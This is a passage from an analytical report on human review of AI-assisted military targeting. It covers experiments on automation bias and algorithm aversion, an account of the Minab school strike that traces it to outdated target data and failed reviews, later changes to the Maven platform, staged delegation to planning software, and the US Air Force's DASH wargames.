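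For planned strikes, the safer default is to let a proposal lapse if no one reviews it in time, since a target such as a depot will usually still be there tomorrow. But some targets will escape, and an enemy who learns the rule could send out decoys to fill the review queue while real launchers get away. Commanders may also be tempted to shorten reviews so that fewer proposals lapse. They should count the lapsed proposals and find out what happened to those targets, to judge whether they need more reviewers.

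The strongest argument against this caution is that delay also kills people. Suppose a drone detects what looks like a rocket launcher, which will leave before a full review is over. There is an 80 percent chance that it is a launcher and a 20 percent chance that it is a lorry carrying three civilians. If it is a launcher and escapes, there is a 50 percent chance that it will fire and kill ten people. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6 civilians, from an immediate strike and 0.8 × 0.5 × 10, or 4 people, from waiting.

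With those numbers, waiting is clearly worse. But if other units will almost certainly find the launcher again, and the chance that it fires first is only 5 percent, the expected deaths from waiting fall to 0.4 and it is better to wait for the review. A commander who sets a default should therefore ask what the target could do in the meantime. This calculation doesn't determine whether the strike is lawful, because a one-in-five chance that the target is a civilian lorry may be too much doubt for any attack.

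Some people make the broader claim that faster targeting shortens wars. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told The Washington Post that the faster Israel can find and remove enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer people will die. This is possible, but the war in Gaza is poor evidence for it. The fighting had lasted 14 months when the newspaper published his remark. About a third of the deaths up to then occurred in the first two months, when the bombing was most intense, according to figures from the Gazan health ministry, which doesn't separate civilians from combatants. Nobody can know whether a slower campaign would have lasted longer and killed more people, or whether it would have killed fewer.

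A force can also keep most of the time that software saves without shortening the review. Suppose it once took three hours to prepare a target and ten minutes to review it, and software cuts the preparation to five minutes. With the same review, the whole process now takes 15 minutes instead of 190. Cutting the review to 20 seconds would save less than ten minutes more. That could matter a great deal when the target is a launcher about to leave, but it would hardly ever matter when the target is a depot.

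## When reviewers accept wrong advice or reject right advice

Ten minutes for each review helps only if reviewers use the time to tell good proposals from bad ones. A planning system might classify a building as a munitions store and propose bombing it. This advice can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can follow or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer follows the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
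|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct use: the enemy loses its shells | Algorithm aversion: the shells reach the guns |
| **The advice is wrong** | Automation bias: aircraft bomb a food warehouse | Correct rejection: the warehouse survives |

The names of the two errors describe tendencies, so one bad result doesn't prove that a reviewer has either. An officer who returns the proposal because the imagery is 40 days old has acted properly, even if the building turns out to be full of shells. Rejecting advice isn't always cautious. The crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner after rejecting a correct identification.

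In a war, people may not learn for months, or ever, which proposals were right, so researchers mostly study these errors with artificial tasks whose answers they know.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

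In most test rounds, a "team member" then recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and participants could keep or change their answer. The team member was either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, regardless of the description.

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who knew a little about AI would rely on it most, because people who knew nothing would distrust it and people who knew a lot would recognize its faults. The results fit this prediction. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers in response to AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people whose knowledge and experience scores were close to the average, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. The average score was only 0.23 on a scale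 from 0 to 1, so the people who relied most on AI still knew fairly little about it.

These rates include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so the 25 percent isn't an error rate. A better measure of judgment is the share of changes made on AI advice that were improvements. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share was only about half for those who knew little about AI, but nearly 70 percent for those who knew a lot. However, the sample included few real experts, as only 25 people answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

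People's responses also depended on how the adviser was described. They changed their answers most often for a human analyst with extensive training, but if the adviser was still in testing, they preferred the AI. Reviewers might therefore defer more to a planning system that is still being tested than to an analyst who is still being trained.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured the two errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

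The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Both groups failed to follow right advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4 percent for the cadets and 45.1 percent for the civilians. These figures don't show that future officers reject almost half of the good advice they get.

All four percentages are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong. There were 516 such rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians. The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of their rounds, but the advice was wrong in only about half of the 516. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

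Another problem with the 45 percent figures is that cadets counted as "following" advice only if they changed an answer to match it. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", saw the AI recommend "enemy" and kept the answer counted as not following right advice. Suppose the advice was right in half of the cadets' rounds, or 258, and their first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice. They would already have had the right answer in about 199 of those rounds, leaving only 59 in which they had an answer to correct. So most of the 229 cases recorded as algorithm aversion were probably cases of agreement.

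The civilians were right only 52 percent of the time in practice, little better than guessing. More of their 718 recorded cases must have been real refusals to accept a correction, so the groups may differ even though their percentages are nearly equal. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. The counts can't support this conclusion, although they acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

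It is also debatable whether following the wrong advice was unreasonable. Someone who is almost guessing has good reason to listen to a system described as extensively tested, and participants didn't know that the advice was right only about half the time. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The rates for civilians barely differed, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Given what participants had been told, the cadets' pattern is closer to calibrated trust.

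West Point's training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it. The cadets were more likely than the civilians to be men and to study science or engineering. They also took the test three years after the civilians, when people had more experience with AI tools. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit.

### How many of 50 wrong proposals would pass

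The hypothetical system described earlier makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong. If reviewers followed wrong advice at the cadets' adjusted rate of 8.3 percent, they would approve about 4 of the 50. At the civilians' rate of 18.2 percent, they would approve about 9.

Even within the experiment, this is too optimistic, because the rates count only people who changed a right answer to a wrong one. If a participant had already made the same mistake as the AI, the study counted that round as a rejection of wrong advice because the answer didn't change. The table adds these shared mistakes, assuming that first answers were wrong as often as in practice and that people kept an answer when the AI agreed with it.

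| Of 50 wrong proposals | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer changes a right answer to match the AI | 4 | 9 |
| The reviewer had already made the same mistake | 12 | 24 |
| Total passed | 16 | 33 |

A reviewer who trusts the software no more than it deserves can still approve many wrong proposals. The reviewer and the software are likely to make the same mistake whenever they rely on the same misleading evidence, such as a photograph in which a food warehouse looks like a munitions store.

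These totals don't predict what would happen in combat. The participants compared a drawing with a guide and gave their own answer before they saw any advice. A military reviewer usually sees the proposal first, so it can influence how the reviewer reads the evidence. The reviewer also has to judge whether the strike is useful and lawful, and there may be no answer to look up. The 45 percent figures are even less suitable for this kind of calculation. Applying them to the 950 right proposals would give a total of more than 400 rejections, but in many of those cases the reviewer would have agreed with the proposal.

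### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting tool

A later study, *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), came closer to a reviewer's work. Shereshevsky, Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech built a replica of an AI system that a military uses for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (University of Haifa, 2025) describes a plan to show participants intelligence about a target, attributed either to AI or to human analysts, and see which they relied on more. According to the description, participants might defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and doubts about who would be accountable for its errors.

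Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than AI, especially when the strike would do a lot of harm to civilians. The team found no evidence of automation bias. In the study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the team calls this result "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

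This is good evidence that these participants trusted the AI less than they trusted analysts, but it doesn't show that they trusted the AI too little. Suppose participants approve 70 percent of strikes when the intelligence comes from analysts and 60 percent of the same strikes when it comes from AI. If only half of the strikes are justified, participants approve too many in both cases, and their lower trust in AI brings them closer to the right number. To show algorithm aversion in the strict sense, researchers would also need to know that the AI's advice was at least as reliable as the analysts'.

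Reviewers could save lives by being more suspicious of AI when many civilians are at risk, but this depends on an accurate estimate of the harm, as does sorting proposals by risk.

### What explanations change

The Israeli team also tested whether explanations affect trust. When participants received more detail about the intelligence, their preference for human analysts shrank, according to the abstract. Shereshevsky reports that it disappeared. According to the abstract, explanations also led participants to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully.

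A reviewer who accepts more advice isn't necessarily better, though. Suppose that, without explanations, a reviewer approves 80 percent of the 950 right proposals and 20 percent of the 50 wrong ones. The table compares two kinds of explanation that might be added.

| | Right proposals approved | Wrong proposals approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 760 | 10 | 770 |
| Explanation that makes all advice more persuasive | 855 | 15 | 870 |
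| Explanation that helps the reviewer find mistakes | 855 | 5 | 860 |

Explanations that persuade reviewers and explanations that expose mistakes would both make reviewers seem less averse to AI, and would lead to nearly the same total number of approvals. But reviewers would approve three times as many wrong proposals with the persuasive explanations. An experiment can distinguish the two kinds only if it includes wrong advice and counts how often people follow it.

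In research on intelligence work, the National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI's recommendations were more explainable. People who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Self-described non-experts were more likely to accept an AI's recommendations when the presentation changed each time, which suggests that format alone can affect acceptance.

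Kahn and colleagues cite research that favours designs that prompt people to question advice and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For the munitions store, a link to the original photograph would therefore probably be more useful than a note that the software had recognized crates and trucks. The reviewer could check the photograph for things the software had missed, such as a school playground.

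### When people trust their own eyes

In an Australian Army-funded experiment, AI labels made no detectable difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger appeared. They clicked the mouse if they decided to shoot.

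In one set of clips, the stranger carried a rifle or a camera, and in the other, a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels, either right or wrong, like those an AI vision system might draw around objects. The trainees had orders to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the correct decision.

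The trainees did make mistakes that good labels might have prevented. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, which is common for yes-or-no choices, trainees watching the sharper footage decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle. When the stranger had a camera, they were right only about 29 percent of the time and usually shot. In the clips with a phone or a gun, they were right about 95 percent of the time on average.

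Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted what they could see more than the labels. The researchers had also warned them that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. In a longer report on the same experiments, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident in their own perceptions.

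People who were unsure of what they had seen behaved very differently in another simulation, described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot warned participants that it could make mistakes, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

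In the first of two experiments, with 135 participants, people reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. They still used some judgment, as they were more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones. If they had reversed both equally often, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 percent. On average, people who changed their minds had been 49 percent confident in their first answer, while those who didn't had been 66 percent confident.

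This wasn't a realistic test of drone targeting, and Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't intend it as one. But it suggests that the experiments disagree because the Australian trainees could keep watching the stranger, while the people facing the robot had only a brief memory to rely on. A military reviewer could be in either position, depending on whether the packet includes the original video or only a summary.

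### Volume, orders and weeks of correct advice

Dorsey and Bo count human bias among the things that weaken review. Shereshevsky objects that legal and ethical scholars often ignore evidence that people distrust machines when the stakes are high, and assume without testing that people will rubber-stamp a system's advice. The Israeli results support this objection and make it hard to argue that military personnel will approve a strike simply because a computer recommended it, but Shereshevsky warns that they come from a single study with clear limitations.

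But these experiments didn't reproduce the conditions of the rubber-stamping that officers described in Gaza. One difference is how often the system was right. In the aircraft test, about half the advice was wrong. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

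Suppose a system is right 99.5 percent of the time and an officer reviews 40 proposals a day. On average, the officer will see one wrong proposal every five days, after agreeing with about 199 right ones. By then, checking may feel like a waste of time. More accurate software could therefore reduce the number of mistakes while making reviewers more likely to miss those that remain.

The experiments also involved little work. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it can't show how cadets would treat their fiftieth packet at the end of a night shift. Fatigue might increase either error, depending on which choice takes less effort. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a proposal if approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation, but may let a good proposal lapse if approval requires three signatures.

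A long shift also gives reviewers more chances to overlook what the software hasn't flagged. This is another form of automation bias, called an error of omission. For example, an analyst might not look for a clinic beside a target because the screen shows no warning about one. Kahn and colleagues could test only how people responded to advice, so their results don't show how often cadets would make this mistake.

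Orders may matter most in whether reviewers accept an algorithm's advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a military's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the organization's decision, not the operator's bias. In a disputed report quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*, Abraham writes that the army didn't require officers to check why Lavender had chosen a person. If that was true in some units, an officer there could have distrusted Lavender and still approved its suggestions.

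The experiments and the reports of rubber-stamping can both be right. Military personnel may prefer a human analyst when asked for their own judgment, but they may have little chance to act on that preference under pressure to approve dozens of strikes a day. No experiment so far shows whether reviewers in war more often accept wrong advice or reject right advice.

The remedy depends on the cause. Teaching officers about automation bias won't do much for an officer who has 20 seconds per target and orders not to look further. That officer needs more time, access to the evidence and permission to say no. An officer who has all of these and still rejects good advice may need to see how often the system has been right in similar conditions.

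## The Minab school strike and what human approval missed

Most of those experiments tested one person making one decision. A real target passes through several reviewers, sometimes over many years, but none of them prevented the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, cruise missiles hit the school during lessons. AP News (2026) called this the deadliest reported strike of the war.

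### From naval compound to school

The school building once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, the Iranians converted the building between 2013 and 2016. They fenced it off from the compound, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The compound next door remained a lawful target.

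The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to American commands, kept labelling the school as part of the base. The main target database dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its data by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation relayed by The Decoder. Outdated target data was also a problem before Minab, as some of the data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

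The analyst's 2019 remark was recorded in a tool that was not linked to that database, and it never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. US Senator Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to the defense secretary that the department had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, according to The Decoder. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least two years after the building became a school, and probably showed the sports field and the new entrances. A limit on the age of images would have forced someone to get a newer one. But that person would still have had to ask what the building was for, not just confirm that it stood at the recorded coordinates.

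### The approval and the strike

The base was probably a deliberate target. Albergotti reports that it would have been on a list that US Central Command (CENTCOM) had compiled over decades and military lawyers had examined. CENTCOM officers then reportedly produced the coordinates from the DIA's data without checking it against current images.

In the last 24 to 48 hours before such a strike, reviewers normally check the targets again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

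It is also unclear whether other analysts vetted the evidence behind the target. The Decoder describes vetting as optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. However, CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence, which suggests that they skipped some safeguards.

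Accounts of the strike differ in the details. Just Security places it between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m. and counts three missiles. A UN fact-finding mission places it between 10:30 and 11:30 and found that two hit the school, as quoted in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Both say children moved to another part of the building after the first explosion and a second missile hit them there. According to Just Security, the principal had taken them to a prayer room and was phoning parents to collect them.

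The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships. No other country in the war is known to have it.

There is no final count of the dead. The UN mission's figure is at least 156. Just Security and Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) both give at least 165. Iranian state media reported 168, which the UN human rights chief also cited in OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026). Iran's foreign minister put the toll at more than 175 students and teachers, according to TRT World's *Iran slams 'calculated' US school strike as war crime at UN*.

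The highest figure, about 180, comes from Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The number of children is also uncertain. Iranian officials put it at around 120. Airwars, a research group that records the names and ages of people killed in such strikes, reports more than 100 in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

### What officials have said in public

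President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. Other officials, including the secretaries of state and defense, said the United States would not "deliberately target" a school, as Lawfare recounts. In June, Trump said "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. None of these statements explains how a school ended up on the list.

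The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found American forces likely responsible. It appointed a general from outside CENTCOM, the command that prepared the target, to lead it. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that CENTCOM has held it since.

In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end". In July, Kaine asked the defense secretary when the report would appear and who still had to sign it. In October, Bloomberg reported that the defense secretary's advisers had told staff the report would be withheld until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). There was no sign of its release by early December.

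### What Bloomberg's sources and the UN mission found

Most of what the public knows about the inquiry's findings comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays their account of a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

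*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the same investigation, adds staff cuts to the list of causes, including cuts at the Pentagon's civilian-protection office. The headline overstates the findings, because AI is only one of the causes the summary gives. It's also unclear how much weight the investigators gave each cause.

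The UN mission, three independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, relied on interviews, satellite images, video and an analysis of the munitions. It concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact and had not been hit by a stray missile aimed at the base. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the failure to update the database and confirm the target went beyond negligence, and that the United States had struck "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

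The mission's report isn't legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it. In the statements quoted in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, they attacked the Human Rights Council and accused Iran of war crimes, but didn't address whether the missiles were aimed at the school.

The UN mission's account matches the leaks on that point. The missiles hit the building the planners had chosen, but the planners had misidentified it, so a more accurate missile would have made no difference.

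### What precautions required

Just Security traces the failure to target development, the second step of the targeting cycle. The law requires as much checking as is feasible with the time and resources available, and here both were plentiful. The school was a fixed building in an area American forces could observe, and its conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images. Just Security therefore finds it difficult to reconcile the use of years-old data with the law. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise treats the outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

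CENTCOM also couldn't leave the checking to the DIA. Under American doctrine, targeting officers must use current data and review all sources of intelligence, so they can't simply accept the label in a database. They share that responsibility with their lawyers and the approving commander.

The other legal tests would not have exposed the mistake. If the staff believed the building was an unoccupied military facility, they might have expected few or no civilian deaths, and the strike would have passed the proportionality test. A lawyer relying on the DIA's label would also have had no reason to object on grounds of distinction.

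Whether anyone committed a crime is a separate question. According to Just Security, a conviction for intentionally attacking a civilian object is unlikely, because nobody in the chain appears to have known that the building was a school. The UN mission based its finding on recklessness, which requires awareness of a risk but not knowledge that the building was a school.

The bypassed warnings matter for both arguments. They concerned targets in Iran generally, so a commander who ignored them may have known that some of the data was bad without knowing about this school. That could support a finding of recklessness, but it wouldn't prove intent.

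Just Security regards dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, as a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and negligently failed to carry it out. This would be hard if each reviewer could point to someone earlier in the chain who was supposed to check.

A single approval for several missiles gives no one an obvious moment to stop the attack. If CENTCOM had programmed all the missiles in advance, nobody may have looked at the site between the first explosion and the second. Just Security has called for the investigation to establish whether anyone did, because the duty to take constant care to spare civilians continues during an attack.

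### What the reviewers could have seen

There was evidence against the DIA's label, but little of it seems to have reached the people who prepared or approved the strike.

| Evidence | What it indicated | Who could have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| The DIA's label | Part of a military base | Anyone using the target data |
| The analyst's remark from 2019 | The site had changed | Users of a separate intelligence tool |
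| Imagery about seven years old | Probably the walls, entrances and sports field | Anyone who opened it and looked closely |
| The school's online presence and an Iranian business listing | A working school | Anyone who searched the internet |
| A current satellite image | A school separate from the base | Anyone who requested one |

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gathered and analysed the intelligence. The table supports this view, since an internet search or a close look at a recent image would probably have revealed the mistake. But the sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike, before the formal inquiry had produced its first report. Their explanation also accounts better for how the mistake arose than for why it got through later reviews, which exist because analysts often make mistakes.

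Those later reviews could work only if they used different evidence. Suppose four people review a target, and each has a 70 percent chance of spotting a wrong label by examining fresh evidence. If their chances are independent, all four will miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But if they only check that the target list matches the database, all four will miss it every time and approve the target. Repeated revalidation at Minab may have worked like this.

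Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A shortage of specialists would help explain why no one answered a 2019 remark for more than six years.

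### How much AI and speed contributed

The DIA's label was wrong long before any AI system used it. The planners of the 1999 Belgrade embassy strike reportedly relied on an outdated map, so this kind of mistake doesn't require AI. Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argue that AI amplifies existing failures.

Maven could have done this by placing an old label on the same clean map as a detection from that morning. Just Security says that software that carried over the DIA's codes without checking them might have given the mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". To test this explanation, investigators would need to know what the reviewers saw and whether they would have looked at the original images without the software. Officials told Bloomberg that the military relied heavily on AI, which makes the explanation more plausible, but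 they didn't publish the reviewers' screens.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. That depends on which information it receives. A program with only the DIA's database would have repeated the label and could have helped cause the strike. If it had compared the target list with public maps, it would probably have found the school and could have helped prevent the strike.

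Time pressure is a weaker explanation for the Minab strike than for strikes on targets that appeared during the fighting. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told the House Armed Services Committee that AI had shortened the time CENTCOM needs to synchronize its targeting, and that the number of users had quadrupled and daily AI data use had grown eightfold. None of this hurried the reviewers in 2019 or 2022, before the war began, when the building was already a school.

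Haste could still have affected the last review. More than 1,000 targets were due to be struck on the first day. If recent images were available, an analyst might need 15 minutes to study a target's image and search for the site online. A thousand checks would take 250 hours, so 11 people could do them in two 12-hour days. CENTCOM could surely have found 11 people before a war whose opening it had helped to plan. If it was too busy to make these checks, that was largely because of how it had assigned its staff.

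The remaining explanation is the cuts to civilian-protection staff. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said someone should have asked whether the site was still a military target and whether there were civilians in it. "None of that happened," he said, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Civilian-protection specialists might have noticed the school even if they had accepted the DIA's label, because they would have looked for civilians around the base.

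But the cuts can't explain why the label was originally wrong, or why it stayed wrong for years before they happened. There is also little public evidence that the cuts were a cause. That evidence would be stronger if the Pentagon disclosed which targets the office had examined before the cuts, and whether Minab was due for a check.

The most likely account combines these explanations. Analysts left a wrong label in the database, and later reviewers relied on it without examining independent evidence. Fast software, a busy first day and fewer specialists then made it less likely that anyone would recheck the label. A recent image would probably have been enough to stop the strike if someone responsible for identifying the building had seen it.

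### The changes to Maven

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. The military has also added more open-source data, such as material from the public internet, and strengthened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a commander authorizes a strike.

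The extra data would probably have helped most at Minab, because it could have added the school's online presence to the system planners were using. The new flags will help only if people act on them. Commanders had already bypassed warnings in February, and most flags may be false alarms.

Suppose a list has 2,000 fixed targets, 10 of them wrongly labelled. If the software flags 9 of those 10 and 5 percent of the rest, it will produce about 109 flags, and only about one in twelve will be a real mistake. An analyst who has dismissed 30 flags in a row may also dismiss the flag on the school. Yet checking all 109 would take only about 55 hours, at half an hour each. The military could require someone to resolve every flag before approval, and record who did so and with what evidence.

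Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, and Pentagon officials stress that it doesn't select or remove targets by itself. An analyst may therefore see a flag in Maven, confirm that the building is a school and remove it from the target list, while the database still labels it a base. Unless someone corrects the database, another planner may nominate the same building later. The 2019 remark failed in much the same way.

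A person should confirm each correction before the software changes the database, because the software could mistake a barracks for a school, or an enemy could list a headquarters as a clinic on a public map. Once confirmed, a correction also needs a deadline and someone responsible for entering it. Kaine asked the Pentagon which formal procedures analysts have for reporting a doubtful target, and what happens after they report one. The answers would indicate whether a warning like the one from 2019 would reach a commander today.

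### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The Minab strike supports this warning even if AI contributed little to it. People reviewed the target and a commander could refuse it, but the missiles hit a building that nobody in the chain appears to have recognized as a school.

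The approval may still have been a meaningful check, because a commander can order a new image, ask when someone last confirmed a label, or strike the base and leave out a building that nobody can vouch for. If the commander at Minab had these options and ignored warnings that the data was old, the main failure was one of command. If the packet contained only a label and coordinates, without dates, and there was no time to ask for more, the commander had authority over the strike but little chance to use it well. The unpublished report may show which happened.

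## How trust in a planning system is earned and lost

Everyone who works with the revised Maven has to decide how far to rely on it. A commander decides this for a whole staff by setting how long the review takes and what rank the approver must hold. If a captain may now approve in three minutes what a colonel used to study for an hour, the commander has delegated more to the software, even though a human still makes every decision.

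A careful force would widen this delegation in stages, each of which supplies evidence for the next. For software that proposes strikes on munitions stores, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the system does | What the force learns |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Labels images of buildings whose use analysts already know | How often it errs, including at night and in snow |
| Exercises | Proposes strikes in a simulated war | Whether its plans are as good as a human staff's |
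| Shadow use | Makes proposals in a real operation, but nobody acts on them | Whether later evidence confirms them |
| Full review | Sends every proposal to a full review | Which kinds of proposal turn out to be wrong, and why |
| Bounded delegation | Sends some kinds of proposal to a shorter review | Whether errors stay rare |

In the last stage, the commander might allow the shorter review only for stores at least 500 metres from any home, in one province, for 30 days. The permission then lapses unless someone renews it, even if no one has noticed a problem.

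The bounds should be based on the record of past proposals. The hypothetical system described earlier made 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong. Suppose 800 concerned depots, with 8 errors, and 200 concerned vehicles, with 42 errors. The overall error rate of 5 percent is misleading, because the rate is 1 percent for depots and 21 percent for vehicles. A commander could shorten the review for depots and keep it the same for vehicles.

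The staff can judge the Planning system by its record only if they find out which proposals were actually wrong. If they count a proposal as right whenever a reviewer approves it, every revalidation of the school in Minab would have counted as a success. Rejected proposals are harder to check, because nobody strikes the target and sees what was inside. The staff could keep watching a sample of the buildings in those proposals to see whether army trucks turn up.

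### The DASH experiments

The best public example of the exercise stage is the US Air Force's DASH series. Software teams spend about two weeks building planning tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, try them in a simulation. The table includes MASH, a follow-on that combined several tools.

| Experiment | Speed | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | Software about 7 times faster | No more mistakes than humans |
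| DASH-2, July 2025 | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes for humans | Error rates similar to humans'; about 70 percent valid for one vendor |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for humans | 97 percent viable for the best tool, 48 percent for humans |
| MASH, May 2026 | 5 or 6 tasks in the time of one | No published figure |

Officials' figures for the software's speed vary. The DASH-2 times reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) imply that the software was 120 times faster than humans, or 400 times faster in options per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the gain in the same experiment at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

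The subtle errors in DASH-2 included choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The Air Force was partly responsible for such errors. A human planner would have thought of the weather without being told, but according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, the Air Force had given the software no weather data in some experiments.

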